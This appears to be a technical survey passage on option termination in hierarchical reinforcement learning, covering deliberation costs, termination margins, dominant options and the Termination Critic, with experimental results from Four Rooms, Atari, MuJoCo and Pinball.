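Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, divide the loss caused by the commitment problem into two parts. *Execution suboptimality* is the loss from running options to their end when the agent could have chosen again. *Policy suboptimality* is the loss from training the policy over options to assume it must commit to each option.

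Their example is a small grid where every step gives a reward of -1 and the agent sometimes moves an extra cell by chance. They calculated the expected return of two policies over options, each under both ways of running options.

| The policy over options is best for | Return when options run to their end | Return when the agent chooses at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Running options to their end | −12 | −11 |
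| Choosing at every step | −14 | −8 |

An agent trained to commit takes one fewer step if it starts choosing at every step, and three fewer still if it also learns a policy for choosing that way. That policy does worst of all when the agent has to commit, perhaps because it relies on correcting course after a slip. Liu and Jing prove that, in an agent with two levels, if a policy over options is optimal when the agent has to commit, choosing at every step never lowers its return. Like the 1999 interruption theorem, the result assumes exact values. It can fail in deeper hierarchies, where a lower level may have a different reward from the level above.

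They then tested trained option-critic agents in twelve versions of Four Rooms that differed in the kind and strength of the disturbance and in the number of options. In all twelve, ignoring the learned terminations and choosing an option at every step reduced the number of steps taken, by 6% to 28%. This suggests that these options lasted longer than one step, since otherwise the change would have made no difference.

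Training the agent for choosing an option at every step helped further. In one method, the agent still ran each option until it terminated while collecting experience, but its policy over options learned values that assumed a choice at every step. With eight options and a one-in-three chance of a slip, letting the original agent choose at every step cut the average number of steps from 28.9 to 23.4, and the new training cut it to 16.8.

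The benefit also appeared in hierarchies that don't use options. In four simulated robot tasks, Liu and Jing took trained agents whose upper level sets target positions and let that level set a new target at every step. The success rate rose from 49% to 72% in a four-legged robot task to which they had added randomness, and by two to three percentage points in the other three tasks.

### Committing while learning

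An agent that commits to an option may reach places it would rarely find by choosing again at every step. In their other paper, Liu and Jing cite a 2019 study by Nachum and colleagues that attributed most of the benefit of hierarchies with target positions to better exploration. The semi-Markov paper has some evidence that this applies to options, since in the two Four Rooms settings it highlights, agents that chose at every step from the start of training did worse than agents that began by committing.

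This is hard to reconcile with the same researchers' finding that fixing β at 1 made no clear difference to the frozen agents. One possible explanation is that the two experiments changed different things. When β is 1, each option's value already assumes that the agent will choose again after one step. In the semi-Markov paper, each option still learns as if it would run until its own termination function ended it, even though another option may take over after one step. It then learns partly from actions it didn't choose, a mismatch that Liu and Jing point out. This mismatch, rather than weaker exploration, could explain the poor results.

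They also tried a schedule in which the agent commits to its options for the first 500 episodes and then chooses at every step. In all twelve versions of Four Rooms, agents trained this way needed fewer steps than agents that committed to their options throughout training and chose at every step only in the test.

Riemer and colleagues used the opposite schedule. In one set of Atari experiments, they trained with no termination margin for the first 15 million steps and then raised the margin in stages, reasoning that it might only hinder the agent before it had learned anything useful. Neither paper compares its schedule with the reverse order, so it remains open whether long options help most early or late in training.

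## How do deliberation costs and termination margins lengthen options?

Maximizing return doesn't inherently favor long options, so researchers who want them have to add an incentive. A *termination margin* is a constant added to the option advantage so that an option keeps running unless another is clearly better. A *deliberation cost*, written η, is a penalty the agent incurs whenever an option terminates. The two are closely related, and more recent methods replace the constant with a cost that changes during training.

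### A margin on the option advantage

Bacon and colleagues added a margin of ξ = 0.01 in their four Atari games. The update to the termination function became

θ ← θ − α (∂β(s′)/∂θ) (A(s′, o) + ξ).

β now rises only if the current option is worth less than a fresh choice by more than 0.01. Suppose the best option in some state is worth 0.70, and V is the value of the best option. An option worth 0.60 has an advantage of −0.10, and the margin hardly changes that. An option worth 0.695 has an advantage of −0.005, which the margin turns into +0.005, so its β falls. The best option's own advantage goes from zero to +0.01. This is the biggest change, because without a margin nothing brings the best option's β back down after noise has raised it.

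The margin lowers β only slowly, though. With a sigmoid β, a step size of 0.25 and no noise, the best option's β takes about 9,900 updates to fall from 0.5 to 0.05. With noise, the margin also has to outweigh the upward drift. The earlier noise example had eight equally good options, the number Bacon and colleagues used on Atari, and errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, which gave a mean advantage of −0.142. By the same calculation, a margin of 0.01 would stop the drift in that example only if the standard deviation were below about 0.007.

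### The earlier margin in planning

The idea came from planning, where the agent already knows how the environment works and only has to compute what to do. Mann, Mankowitz and Mannor (2014), in *Time-Regularized Interrupting Options (TRIO)*, started from options that somebody else had designed and changed only when they end. They applied the 1999 interruption rule over and over, recomputing the values as they went, and proved that this converges to the best result that ending the given options early can achieve. It also made the options shorter and shorter. They therefore changed the rule so that an option that has run for t steps ends only if

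Q(s, o) < V(s) − ρ(t),

where V(s) is the value of the best option and ρ(t) is a margin that never grows with t. In most of their experiments it was ρ(t) = b^t R_max, where R_max is the largest reward the agent can get in one step and b is a number between 0 and 1. With b = 0.5 and R_max = 1, another option has to be better by more than 0.5 after one step, but only by 0.03 after five steps and 0.001 after ten. This margin mainly protects options that have just started.

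The margin must not apply at any point where the option already ended in the previous round. Otherwise the algorithm could alternate forever between a longer and a shorter version of the same option. With this exception it converges, but only to a local optimum, which may be worse than the result without a margin.

Mann and colleagues tried the method on two small problems. In the first, four bus routes ran north, south, east and west across a city without ever ending, so a passenger could not get from home to a new shopping centre. Interrupting the routes created stops where passengers could change. Adding a constant margin of 0.05 led to an equally good journey with fewer stops. In the second, an agent had to decide when to restock a warehouse. Larger margins made its options last longer, but it earned less because the exact timing of restocking mattered. A margin can lengthen options without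 hurting performance when several ways of dividing up a task are equally good, but it can hurt performance when timing is important.

An agent may not need a margin if it can follow one set of termination probabilities while learning the values for another. *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* (2017) takes this approach.

### Deriving the deliberation cost

*When Waiting is not an Option* derives the margin from an explicit goal, which is to collect as much reward as possible without deliberating too much. If D is the expected discounted sum of deliberation costs and k is the most the designer will allow, the problem is to

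maximise E[return] subject to D ≤ k.

Solving this exactly takes linear programming, which is expensive and doesn't suit an agent that learns without a model of its environment. The paper therefore replaces the limit with a price:

J = E[return] − η D.

This is the *Lagrangian* form of the problem. In principle, the right value of η leads to the same solution as the limit k, but that value differs from task to task, and the paper sets it by hand. The method no longer uses k, so nothing guarantees that an agent trained this way will keep its deliberation below any particular amount.

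The next step is to decide what counts as deliberation. The paper charges one unit of cost for each termination. If option o is running when the agent arrives in s′, ending it is now worth V(s′) − η instead of V(s′), and the value on arrival becomes

U(s′, o) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, o) + β(s′) (V(s′) − η) = Q(s′, o) − β(s′) (A(s′, o) + η).

The only difference from the earlier formula is that A + η has taken the place of A. The rest of the derivation goes through as before, and the termination gradient is

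∂J/∂θ = −Σ μ(s′, o) (∂β(s′)/∂θ) (Aᶜ(s′, o) + η).

The superscript c shows that the values now include future deliberation costs. The cost η thus acts as a margin in the update, as ξ did.

Although the paper calls η a switching cost, the agent also incurs it when it re-selects the option that just ended. This makes long options worth more than short ones. In the ten-step walk to the east doorway, with η = 0.01, the agent that re-selected East at every step incurs a total cost of 0.10 for its ten terminations (before discounting), while the one that ran East without a break incurs 0.01.

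### Whether future costs count

The paper also allows a separate discount factor, λ, for deliberation costs. With λ = γ, the agent discounts them like rewards. With λ = 0, the termination gradient includes only the immediate deliberation cost. The advantage A in the gradient is then the ordinary one, computed from the task reward alone, and the update matches the one Bacon and colleagues used, with η in place of ξ.

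The two settings can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose η is 0.02 and another option is better than the current one by 0.015.

1. With λ = 0, the shortfall is smaller than η, so β falls and the current option tends to continue.
2. Now suppose the current option will have to end at the next step anyway, while the other one would run for a long time. Waiting one step only postpones the payment, which saves 0.0002 with γ = 0.99 and gives up 0.015.
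3. With λ = γ, the value of continuing already includes the payment at the next step, so β rises and the agent tends to switch now.

Harb, Bacon and Precup use a case like this in an earlier version of the work, *Asynchronous Advantage Option-Critic with Deliberation Cost*, to explain why they subtract the cost from the reward as well as adding it to the advantage.

The drawback of a λ closer to 1 is that the agent has to predict its own terminations further ahead, and these keep changing while it learns. With λ = γ, the deliberation cost also enters the values used to train the intra-option policies and the policy over options. With λ = 0, these policies learn from the task reward alone, and the cost affects them only by changing how long options last.

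### How a long option spreads the cost

To illustrate the benefit of long options, *When Waiting is not an Option* considers an option that continues with the same probability κ in every state. Its expected discounted duration is

d = 1 / (1 − γκ),

and the average deliberation cost per step is η/d = (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.9, γκ is 0.891, so d is about 9.2 steps and the cost is about 0.11η per step. The ordinary average duration is 10 steps. The discounted figure is lower because later steps count for less.

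| Continuation probability κ | Discounted duration | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | η |
| 0.5 | 2.0 steps | 0.51η |
| 0.9 | 9.2 steps | 0.11η |
| 0.99 | 50.3 steps | 0.02η |

Lengthening an option from one step to about nine removes 89% of the deliberation cost, and going from nine to fifty removes only another 9%. But the cost keeps falling as options get longer, so between two options of equal value, the longer one always has the lower cost. A deliberation cost can therefore also produce options that run for the whole episode.

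### The Atari scores

The paper tested the method on Amidar, Asterix, Breakout and Hero, training for up to 80 million frames with η between 0 and 0.03. Higher costs quickly reduced the average termination probability, which had risen to 100% without a cost. In Amidar, the agent with a cost ended its options mostly at intersections, where it had a real choice of direction. The final scores were:

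| Setting | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| λ = 0, η = 0.010 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| λ = 0, η = 0.020 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| λ = 0, η = 0.030 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| λ = γ, η = 0.005 | 323 | 3,200 | 407 | 0 |
| λ = γ, η = 0.010 | 421 | 700 | 182 | 13,835 |
| λ = γ, η = 0.015 | 650 | 3,500 | 416 | 14,275 |
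| λ = γ, η = 0.020 | 285 | 6,800 | 383 | 13,970 |
| λ = γ, η = 0.025 | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |
| λ = γ, η = 0.030 | 567 | 2,450 | 392 | 19,745 |

Agents with a deliberation cost scored higher than the agent without one in 27 of the 36 comparisons. The effect was largest in Hero, where eight of the nine cost settings gave at least five times the score of the agent without a cost. In Breakout, only five of the nine settings gave a higher score.

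The best value of η is much harder to determine. With λ = γ, the Asterix score falls from 3,200 to 700, climbs to 8,700 and drops to 2,450 as η increases. In Hero, the smallest cost led to a score of zero. The paper reports one score per setting and no spread, so some of these jumps may come from differences between training runs rather than from η. The scores also don't show that foresight helps, since the simple margin with η = 0.02 did better than no cost in all four games, while λ = γ did so at only two of its six settings.

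In earlier runs, Harb and colleagues found that the same deliberation cost can help in one game and hurt in another. They raised the cost gradually over the first half of training. In Alien, a final cost of 0.025 lengthened the options and improved the score. In Asterix, the same final cost lengthened the options early and slowed learning. With a final cost of 0.01, options in Asterix stayed short until halfway through training, and the agent overtook the others as its options began to lengthen.

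### Why the right cost depends on the reward

The termination gradient adds the deliberation cost η to a difference between values. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the values and advantages also grow tenfold, and η has to grow tenfold to have the same effect. A cost of 0.02 has a large effect if the options' values differ by 0.01 and almost none if they differ by 10. *When Waiting is not an Option* gives this as the reason the same cost reduced terminations by different amounts in different games.

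The scale can also change within one task, because values usually grow as the agent learns to collect more reward. A constant η then has its strongest effect early, when the agent has learned least about its options. Riemer and colleagues point out that in a hierarchy with more than two levels, the cost applies at several of them, so the same η has a stronger overall effect.

The scaling problem arose in *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, which tested agents on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The agents had two options and trained for a million steps with 12 random seeds. In most tasks they learned faster and scored higher than an agent that chose single actions, but the gain did not rise steadily with the deliberation cost η. The researchers divided the rewards by 10 to keep the termination gradient stable, which made any given η ten times as large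 relative to the reward.

The clearest gain was in a task the researchers had built, where a one-legged robot had to get past slippery blocks. Only the agent with options succeeded. It used one option to hop along open ground and both to pass a block. In the standard tasks, it used one of the options only to gain speed at the start of the episode. The researchers concluded that η should be learned instead of set by hand.

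A constant deliberation cost also discourages short options when there is no learned termination function. In *Dynamic Decision Frequency with Continuous Options* (2022), the agent picks a duration together with each option, and every decision subtracts a constant from its objective. The constant again has to suit the scale of the rewards.

### A cost that falls as the agent stays

Leal, Melchiades and Ramos (2025), in *A Flexible Approach to Deliberation Cost in the Option-Critic Architecture*, replaced the constant with

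η = 1 / (1 + n),

where n is meant to measure how long the agent has stayed with its current option. The cost is 1 just after a switch, 0.5 when n is 1 and 0.1 when n is 9. Like the margin of Mann and colleagues, it mainly protects an option that the agent has only recently adopted. Leal and colleagues add it to the advantage but don't subtract it from the reward, so it corresponds to λ = 0.

Their algorithm changes n only when an option terminates. It adds one if the option is the same as the previous one and resets n to zero if it is different. An option that runs for fifty steps without terminating leaves n unchanged, so n counts re-selections rather than steps.

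The printed algorithm also appears to have two errors. It stores the "previous" option after the agent has chosen the new one, so the two almost always match and n hardly ever resets. It also adds the termination update, although the paper's earlier formula subtracts it, and this would make good options end sooner. The code used for the experiments may not have these errors.

Leal and colleagues compared their method with plain option-critic over ten seeds in each of four tasks.

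| Task | Plain option-critic | Duration-dependent cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 328.6 | 415.4 | 26% |
| Lunar Lander | 191.3 | 225.7 | 18% |
| MuJoCo Ant | 680.7 | 1,287.5 | 89% |
| MuJoCo Half Cheetah | 1,738.1 | 2,001.5 | 15% |

These are average rewards during training, reported without spreads. The comparison doesn't include a constant η, so it doesn't show whether changing the cost over time helped. Agents with the new cost also switched options less often in Lunar Lander and Half Cheetah, although fewer switches don't by themselves mean longer options.

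The method has no η to tune, but its cost always starts at 1, which fixes its scale. In Four Rooms, with a reward of 1 at the goal, every value lies between 0 and 1, so no option's value can be more than 1 below another's. The cost therefore prevents β from rising at all just after a switch. In a task with rewards in the thousands, the same cost would make almost no difference. Leal and colleagues warn that the agent may become too dependent on a single option, and suggest smoothing the changes in n.

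### A cost based on the next best option

Ammoura and colleagues argue that time spent in an option is the wrong measure, since an option can last a long time without being any good. Their *opportunity cost* depends on how much the agent would lose by giving up the current option:

y(s, o) = max{ 0, Q(s, o) − max Q(s, o′) },

where the second maximum runs over all the other options and the values include deliberation costs. If East is worth 0.9 and the next best option 0.3, ending East costs 0.6. If the two are tied, or another option is better, it costs nothing. Because the cost is a difference between values, it automatically has the same scale as the rewards.

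This cost is combined with the advantage. Suppose the policy over options always picks the best option and the cost is exactly y.

- If the current option is the best, its advantage is zero and the cost equals its lead. β falls, and it falls faster the larger the lead.
- If another option is better, the cost is zero and the advantage is negative. β rises, as it would without a cost.

With a deliberation cost, the best option's β can recover after a mistaken increase, which removes much of the one-way drift. In the earlier noise example, the upward and downward pushes almost cancel when there are two equally good options, but not when there are four, because the highest estimate among three noisy rivals is still too high on average. The mean push with four options is about −0.084, compared with −0.103 without the cost. A constant margin above 0.103 would reverse that drift, but it would also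 protect options that really are worse.

### Why return can't set the cost

The obvious way to learn a deliberation cost is to train it on the same objective as everything else. Ammoura and colleagues prove that this fails. Let C be the learned cost, which can't be negative, and let J⁰ be the agent's return without any cost. With the cost, the objective is

Jᶜ = J⁰ − E[ Σ γ^t β C ],

where the sum runs over the steps of the episode, with β and C taken in each state the agent arrives in. If the options and the policy over options stay fixed, C has no influence on J⁰. It appears only in the term that the agent subtracts, so Jᶜ is never greater than J⁰, and the agent raises Jᶜ by lowering C wherever β is above zero. Training therefore drives the cost to zero.

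Letting the policies change as well doesn't solve the problem, because any policies that a positive cost might lead to would score at least as well on this objective with the cost removed. Ammoura and colleagues therefore train C separately, by moving it towards y. Since y depends on values that already include C, y changes as C changes, and they leave open whether the process always converges.

As the proof shows, a deliberation cost makes long options worthwhile because the designer has chosen to penalize termination. In a 27-step episode in Four Rooms with γ = 0.99, the return is about 0.77 whether options last one step or the whole episode. With a deliberation cost of η = 0.01, an agent whose options all last one step loses about 0.23 of that return. Liu and Jing found that learned termination adds nothing to return, but their finding doesn't apply once deliberation costs are subtracted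 from the return, because ending options at every step can then be clearly worse.

If each decision needs a slow simulation, a designer could measure the time it takes and set the deliberation cost η accordingly. In the Atari agents, however, the large network runs at every step anyway, so η mostly reflects a preference for long options. A designer who only wants fewer decisions can instead directly set how often the agent checks whether to interrupt an option. Klissarov and colleagues describe agents that check only once every k steps.

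A cost may still improve the return indirectly by helping the agent learn better policies, and the Hero scores may be an example. This is a claim about training, so only experiments can support it.

### The methods compared in Four Rooms

The table compares all five methods from the Four Rooms experiment of Ammoura and colleagues. Values are averages over ten seeds, ± the standard deviation between seeds. Every agent reached the goal in every test episode.

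| Method | Steps per episode | Option duration | Terminations | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain option-critic | 26.6 ± 9.1 | 1.46 ± 0.06 | 17.1 ± 7.3 | 7.4 ± 4.5 |
| Constant cost, η = 0.005 | 33.0 ± 20.6 | 1.73 ± 0.18 | 18.5 ± 13.3 | 10.3 ± 9.4 |
| Constant cost, η = 0.01 | 30.2 ± 8.6 | 2.33 ± 0.50 | 11.5 ± 3.6 | 5.2 ± 2.5 |
| Duration-dependent cost | 68.7 ± 36.0 | 27.3 ± 16.7 | 1.6 ± 0.6 | 1.0 ± 0.5 |
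| Opportunity cost | 19.1 ± 4.9 | 3.0 ± 1.5 | 6.7 ± 1.8 | 5.0 ± 1.6 |

All the costs lengthened the options. The duration-dependent cost lengthened them most and also led to by far the longest paths. One possible reason is policy necrosis, since an agent that ends an option only once or twice per episode has few chances to escape a stuck one. The two constant costs made no clear difference to path length, given how much the results varied between seeds.

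The opportunity-cost agent's paths were 28% shorter than those of plain option-critic. The 7.5-step difference is about 2.3 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance, although ten seeds are few for comparing five methods.

Longer commitment to an option doesn't seem to explain the shorter paths. The opportunity-cost agent switched to a different option about once every 3.9 steps, compared with about once every 3.6 for plain option-critic. The opportunity-cost agent's options lasted twice as long mainly because it re-selected the same option less often, about twice per episode instead of ten times, and that alone doesn't shorten a path. The shorter paths may come from better intra-option policies, because the cost also affects the values used to train them.

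### The methods compared in Pinball

In Pinball, the agents trained for 250 episodes on the original layout. The researchers then either moved the goal or rearranged the obstacles, and trained the agents for another 250 episodes. The results below are for agents with γ = 0.999, again with standard deviations over ten seeds.

| Measure | Constant cost, η = 0.02 | Duration-dependent cost | Opportunity cost |
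|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the original layout | 92.6% ± 10.2 | 95.3% ± 3.6 | 99.2% ± 0.4 |
| Success in the first 10 episodes after the goal moved | 18.0% ± 38.2 | 15.0% ± 26.8 | 52.0% ± 27.4 |
| Success in all 250 episodes after the goal moved | 87.8% ± 6.3 | 89.3% ± 11.0 | 96.8% ± 3.7 |
| Success in the first 10 episodes after the obstacles changed | 87.0% ± 30.9 | 74.0% ± 31.7 | 100% ± 0 |
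| Success in all 250 episodes after the obstacles changed | 98.8% ± 2.3 | 96.1% ± 7.3 | 99.9% ± 0.2 |

The opportunity-cost agents had the highest average success rate in every row. The gap was widest just after the goal moved, but all the agents eventually recovered in all ten seeds. Ammoura and colleagues attribute the faster recovery to the cost. When the goal moves, the old options lose their value, their advantage over the alternatives shrinks, and the cost of dropping them falls. They also note that the learned cost can lag behind the change, which would keep the agent on an outdated option for a while.

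The difference between the agents may instead reflect the scale of the rewards. In Pinball, the agent receives 10,000 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 5 for each push on the ball. A deliberation cost of 0.02 is 1/250 of the penalty for one push. The duration-dependent cost is never more than 1, the penalty for a step without a push. Unless the researchers rescaled the rewards, both costs were too small to have much effect on termination, and only the opportunity cost grew with the values. The agents with the two small costs may then have behaved much like plain option-critic, which the researchers left out of this experiment. They also don't report option durations for Pinball, so it is unclear whether the opportunity-cost agents did better because their options lasted longer.

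## Why do some learned options run for the whole episode?

According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), option-critic can degenerate when one option grows to cover the entire task, as well as when options shrink to single actions. An option can grow like this because it gets most of the training, or because a margin or deliberation cost outweighs the differences in value between options.

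An option *dominates* if it controls nearly all of the agent's steps. A dominant option can still end at every step if the agent keeps re-selecting it. A whole-episode option must also have a termination probability β near zero.

### How one option comes to dominate

All the intra-option policies learn from the same return, so nothing assigns them different jobs. Klissarov and Precup (2021), in *Flexible Option Learning*, attribute dominance to a "rich-get-richer" effect, which might unfold like this:

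1. Two untrained options start out equally bad. One of them happens to collect a reward, and the critic's estimate of its value rises.
2. An ε-greedy policy over options with ε = 0.1 now picks that option 95% of the time.
3. Ordinary option-critic trains only the intra-option policy that is running. If both options last equally long, the favourite gets 19 times as much training as its rival.
4. The favourite improves in more and more states, and its lead grows.

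*Diversity Enriched Option-Critic* (Kamat and Precup, 2020) adds that the termination gradient makes this worse because it suppresses the weaker option before the agent has explored it properly.

In a Four Rooms example from *Attention Option-Critic* (Chunduru and Precup, 2022), the trained agent used one of its four options 88% of the time and another 12%, and never used the other two. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of each option's share was between 0.27 and 0.33. It would be about 0.43 if a single option took over completely in every run, so one option's dominance was often only partial.

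Whether a dominant option's β falls toward zero depends on how V is defined. If V is the value of the best option, the dominant option's advantage is zero, so it doesn't push β down. If V is an average, β falls, and it falls faster when the option's lead is larger. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.1, β took about 20,000 updates to fall from 0.5 to 0.05. With a lead of 0.5, it takes about 4,000.

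A small margin is also much more effective when one option dominates. In the earlier noise example, a margin of 0.01 is far too small to stop β from drifting upward when two options are equally good. When one option leads by 0.3, the drift is so weak that the same margin would make that option's β fall.

### A margin that outweighs the value gaps

A large enough margin can produce whole-episode options even if no option dominates. The table adds two margins to the mean advantages from the noise example, where all options are equally good. Training raises β when the total is negative and lowers it when the total is positive.

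| Number of options | Mean advantage | With a margin of 0.02 | With a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.056 | −0.036 | +0.044 |
| 4 | −0.103 | −0.083 | −0.003 |
| 8 | −0.142 | −0.122 | −0.042 |

With two options, the termination probability β still rises from 0.5 to 0.95 in about 2,700 updates when the margin is 0.02, but falls from 0.5 to 0.05 in about 2,300 when the margin is 0.1. At the larger margin, β would fall even if the current option were truly worse than the other by up to about 0.07. If the current option is no worse than that in any state, β falls everywhere and the option never ends.

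In Four Rooms with γ = 0.99, one step in the wrong direction reduces the value by at most about 0.02. While options are short, a margin of 0.1 therefore lowers β even where the current option is heading the wrong way. As options get longer, their mistakes lose more value. Ten steps in the wrong direction and ten steps back reduce the value by about 18%, which can be enough to make β rise again. This doesn't happen for an option that does almost as well as the other options everywhere, because the gap in value isn't large enough in any state.

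A constant margin can't train options toward a moderate duration. In each state, β still moves toward one end of its range, and the margin only affects which end. Suppose an option's mean advantage lies between −0.08 and −0.03, depending on the state. With a margin below 0.03 it becomes a one-step option, and with a margin above 0.08 it becomes a whole-episode option. Only a margin between 0.03 and 0.08 makes it continue in some states and end in others.

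That range can also move during training. With two equally good options, a margin of 0.05 gives a total of −0.006, so β rises slowly. If the errors later halve as the critic improves, the total becomes +0.022 and β falls. The same margin could then take an option from lasting one step to filling the whole episode within a single training run.

Liu and Jing call deliberation costs a stopgap because these costs keep the termination probability β away from 1 without removing what pushes it there. According to these calculations, the same costs can also push β to 0.

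### Termination probabilities of zero or one

When Harutyunyan and colleagues trained option-critic with a deliberation cost in Four Rooms, the learned termination probabilities tended to settle at a constant zero, so that the option never ended, or a constant one, so that it ended after every step. The agent saw the maze from above, and the goal moved at random among eight locations every 20 episodes. The options had no information about the goal's location, but the values used to choose between them did.

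The evidence for this is a set of maps of example options. The paper doesn't report how many options or runs reached each extreme, which deliberation costs they had, or how long the options lasted. The maps therefore show that both outcomes occur, but not that raising the cost turns one into the other. Harutyunyan and colleagues do, however, describe the method as highly sensitive to the cost.

In their learning curves, agents with a deliberation cost did worse on average than agents trained with the researchers' own termination objective. That average covers every cost they tried, so it may include some poorly chosen ones. It also doesn't separate the effect of one-step options from that of whole-episode options.

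### Limiting where the agent chooses an option

One way to prevent dominance is to make each option available only in part of the environment, as the initiation sets of the hand-written hallway options did. Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues (2020), in *Options of Interest*, replaced these sets with a learned *interest function* I(s, o), which is larger where the agent should consider the option more. The probability of choosing option o in state s is proportional to

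I(s, o) π(o | s).

If the policy over options gives two options equal probability and their interests are 0.9 and 0.1, the agent chooses them 90% and 10% of the time. In another room, the interests could be reversed.

The interest function matters only when the agent chooses an option, and the gradient that trains it is multiplied by β. If β is near zero, the agent almost never chooses a new option and training hardly changes the interest function. The function can keep the agent from choosing the same option every time, but it can't directly end an option that is already running.

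In Four Rooms, agents with four options and interest functions reached the goal in roughly 100 fewer steps than ordinary option-critic, averaged over 70 runs. However, the researchers fixed the policy over options to choose uniformly at random, so ordinary option-critic couldn't learn to favour one option. The result is therefore little evidence about whether interest functions prevent one option from dominating.

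In later tests, Khetarpal and colleagues let the agent learn its policy over options. In one, a simulated cheetah earned reward for running forwards and later for running backwards. The agent with interest functions kept one option for each direction, while both of option-critic's options ended up running backwards. PPO, an algorithm without options, did best before the reward changed, but the agent with interest functions did best afterwards. Khetarpal and colleagues reported scores and showed which option was active, but they didn't measure durations. They say that interest functions counteract dominance and frequent switching only "to some extent", and that this wasn't their aim.

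Chunduru and Precup used *attention* to similar effect. Each option has a learned mask of numbers between 0 and 1, which the agent multiplies by its observation before computing that option's value, action probabilities and β. In Four Rooms, the observation is a list with a 1 for the current cell and 0 for all the others. If an option's mask is near zero for several cells, the option receives almost no information in any of them, so its input is nearly the same in each. Training rewards masks that differ between options and penalises masks that change abruptly along the agent's path.

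In the example where one option had an 88% share, the shares with attention were 19.5%, 34.3%, 8.1% and 38.1%. Over ten runs, the standard deviations fell to between 0.17 and 0.19. The method worked less well with eight options. In one example, two options accounted for 70% of use and one was never used. Some runs also failed to learn the task in time, and Chunduru and Precup left them out of the learning curve.

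They argue that the penalty on abrupt changes also makes options last longer, much as a deliberation cost would. But their results are usage shares and scores, which don't measure duration, since an option with a 34% share could last one step or fifty each time it is chosen.

### Rewarding options for behaving differently

Kamat and Precup tried adding a *diversity bonus* to the reward:

(1 − τ) r + τ b,

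where r is the task reward, b measures how much the options' action probabilities differ in the current state, and τ sets the weight of the bonus. In 20 runs on each of several simulated robots, the bonus improved scores over plain option-critic. It didn't reliably prevent dominance. In a walking task, scores later dropped as one option took over.

Kamat and Precup attribute this drop to the neglected option. Noise in the value estimates sometimes made the agent switch to it, and briefly following a poorly trained policy can make a walking robot fall. If they are right, the agent would have done better to stay with the dominant option for the whole episode.

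They therefore also replaced the termination gradient. Under their rule, β rises in states where b is above its average over recent experience and falls where b is below it. There are always some states above the average and some below it, so the rule can't push β in the same direction everywhere.

With this change, agents with two options used both, while in option-critic one option quickly took over on the simulated robots. Scores also improved, although learning was slower at first and needed more experience as the number of options grew. Kamat and Precup counted how many steps each option was active, which measures whether one option dominates but not how long an option runs each time it is chosen. Two options could each control half the steps by alternating at every step or by running for hundreds of steps at a time.

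### Updating all options from each experience

Klissarov and Precup tackled the uneven training directly. After each step, their method updates every option, weighted by the probability that it would have been the one running. If option o was running when the agent arrived in state s, the weights are

- 1 − β(s, o) + β(s, o) π(o | s) for option o
- β(s, o) π(o′ | s) for every other option o′.

Suppose the policy over options chooses two options equally often. The option that wasn't running gets a weight of 0.25 when β = 0.5, but only 0.005 when β = 0.01. The method therefore shares very little experience once an option has become long.

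The weights also match how often each option would be chosen anyway, so a neglected option gets many small updates instead of a few full ones, but its total share of the training doesn't grow. This makes learning less erratic and lets the neglected option learn from actions taken under the dominant one, but it doesn't remove the dominant option's early advantage.

The scores improved considerably. In one simulated walking task, Klissarov and Precup compared their method with the interest-function agent:

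| Number of options | Score with updates to all options | Score with interest functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 617 | 326 |
| 4 | 574 | 238 |
| 8 | 535 | 212 |

Klissarov and Precup also plotted option durations over training, for agents with two options in ten runs per task. With their method, both options lasted several steps in two of the tasks, mainly after they changed the task partway through. The baseline's two options ended up with unequal durations. This baseline is the interest-function agent in the text but ordinary option-critic in the caption. Durations varied widely between runs, and the researchers conclude that their method doesn't fully solve the problem. Some random seeds and learning rates still led to degenerate options.

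### When one option is enough

An option that runs for the whole episode isn't necessarily a failure. Liu and Jing's exploring agents needed only one option to solve Four Rooms with a fixed goal. One option was also enough in a continuous version of the maze, where agents that explored well took 156 steps with one option and 221 with eight. More generally, Klissarov and colleagues say that a hierarchy helps only if it suits the task, and can slow learning if it doesn't.

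A researcher could test whether a dominant option is harmful by comparing it with a single policy that had the same amount of training and exploration. If the two earn the same return, the task didn't need the other options. If the dominant option earns less, it may have become dominant before it had learned to perform well.

The result also depends on what the option can observe. In Harutyunyan and colleagues' task, the options couldn't observe the current goal's location, so no single option could head straight for it. An agent that ran one option for the whole episode couldn't use the goal's location to correct its course after the first choice.

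An option that solves its task can still be a handicap when the task changes. Chunduru and Precup trained agents in Four Rooms for 30,000 episodes, then blocked one of the doorways. Option-critic failed to adapt in several runs, while the agents with attention recovered. Chunduru and Precup suggest that option-critic may have had to relearn its entire policy because its options had already degenerated, whereas an agent with attention had to change only one option.

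## Can an agent learn when to end an option from something other than return?

Margins and deliberation costs adjust an update that still compares option values. Harutyunyan and colleagues' Termination Critic removes that comparison. It trains the termination function β to make each option end in a predictable place, while the intra-option policies and the policy over options still learn from the task reward. Other researchers train β to make different options end in different places, or look for boundaries in recorded behaviour.

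### Making the ending predictable

The Termination Critic relies on an *option model*, P(f | s), which is the probability that an option now in state s will end in state f. The option either ends in s or moves on to another state x, where the same two possibilities arise:

P(f | s) = β(s) 1[f = s] + (1 − β(s)) Σ p(x | s) P(f | x).

Here 1[f = s] is 1 if f and s are the same state and 0 otherwise, and p(x | s) is the probability that the option's policy moves the agent from s to x. In this version of the model, an option can end before taking a step. The equation has the same form as the value equation, so the agent can learn P by bootstrapping.

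Averaging P(f | s) over the states where the option starts gives P̄(f), the overall probability that it ends in f. The Termination Critic trains β to minimise the *entropy* of these probabilities:

H = −Σ P̄(f) log P̄(f).

Entropy measures how uncertain an option's final state is. It is zero if the option always ends in the same state, one bit if it ends equally often in two states, and two bits if it ends equally often in four.

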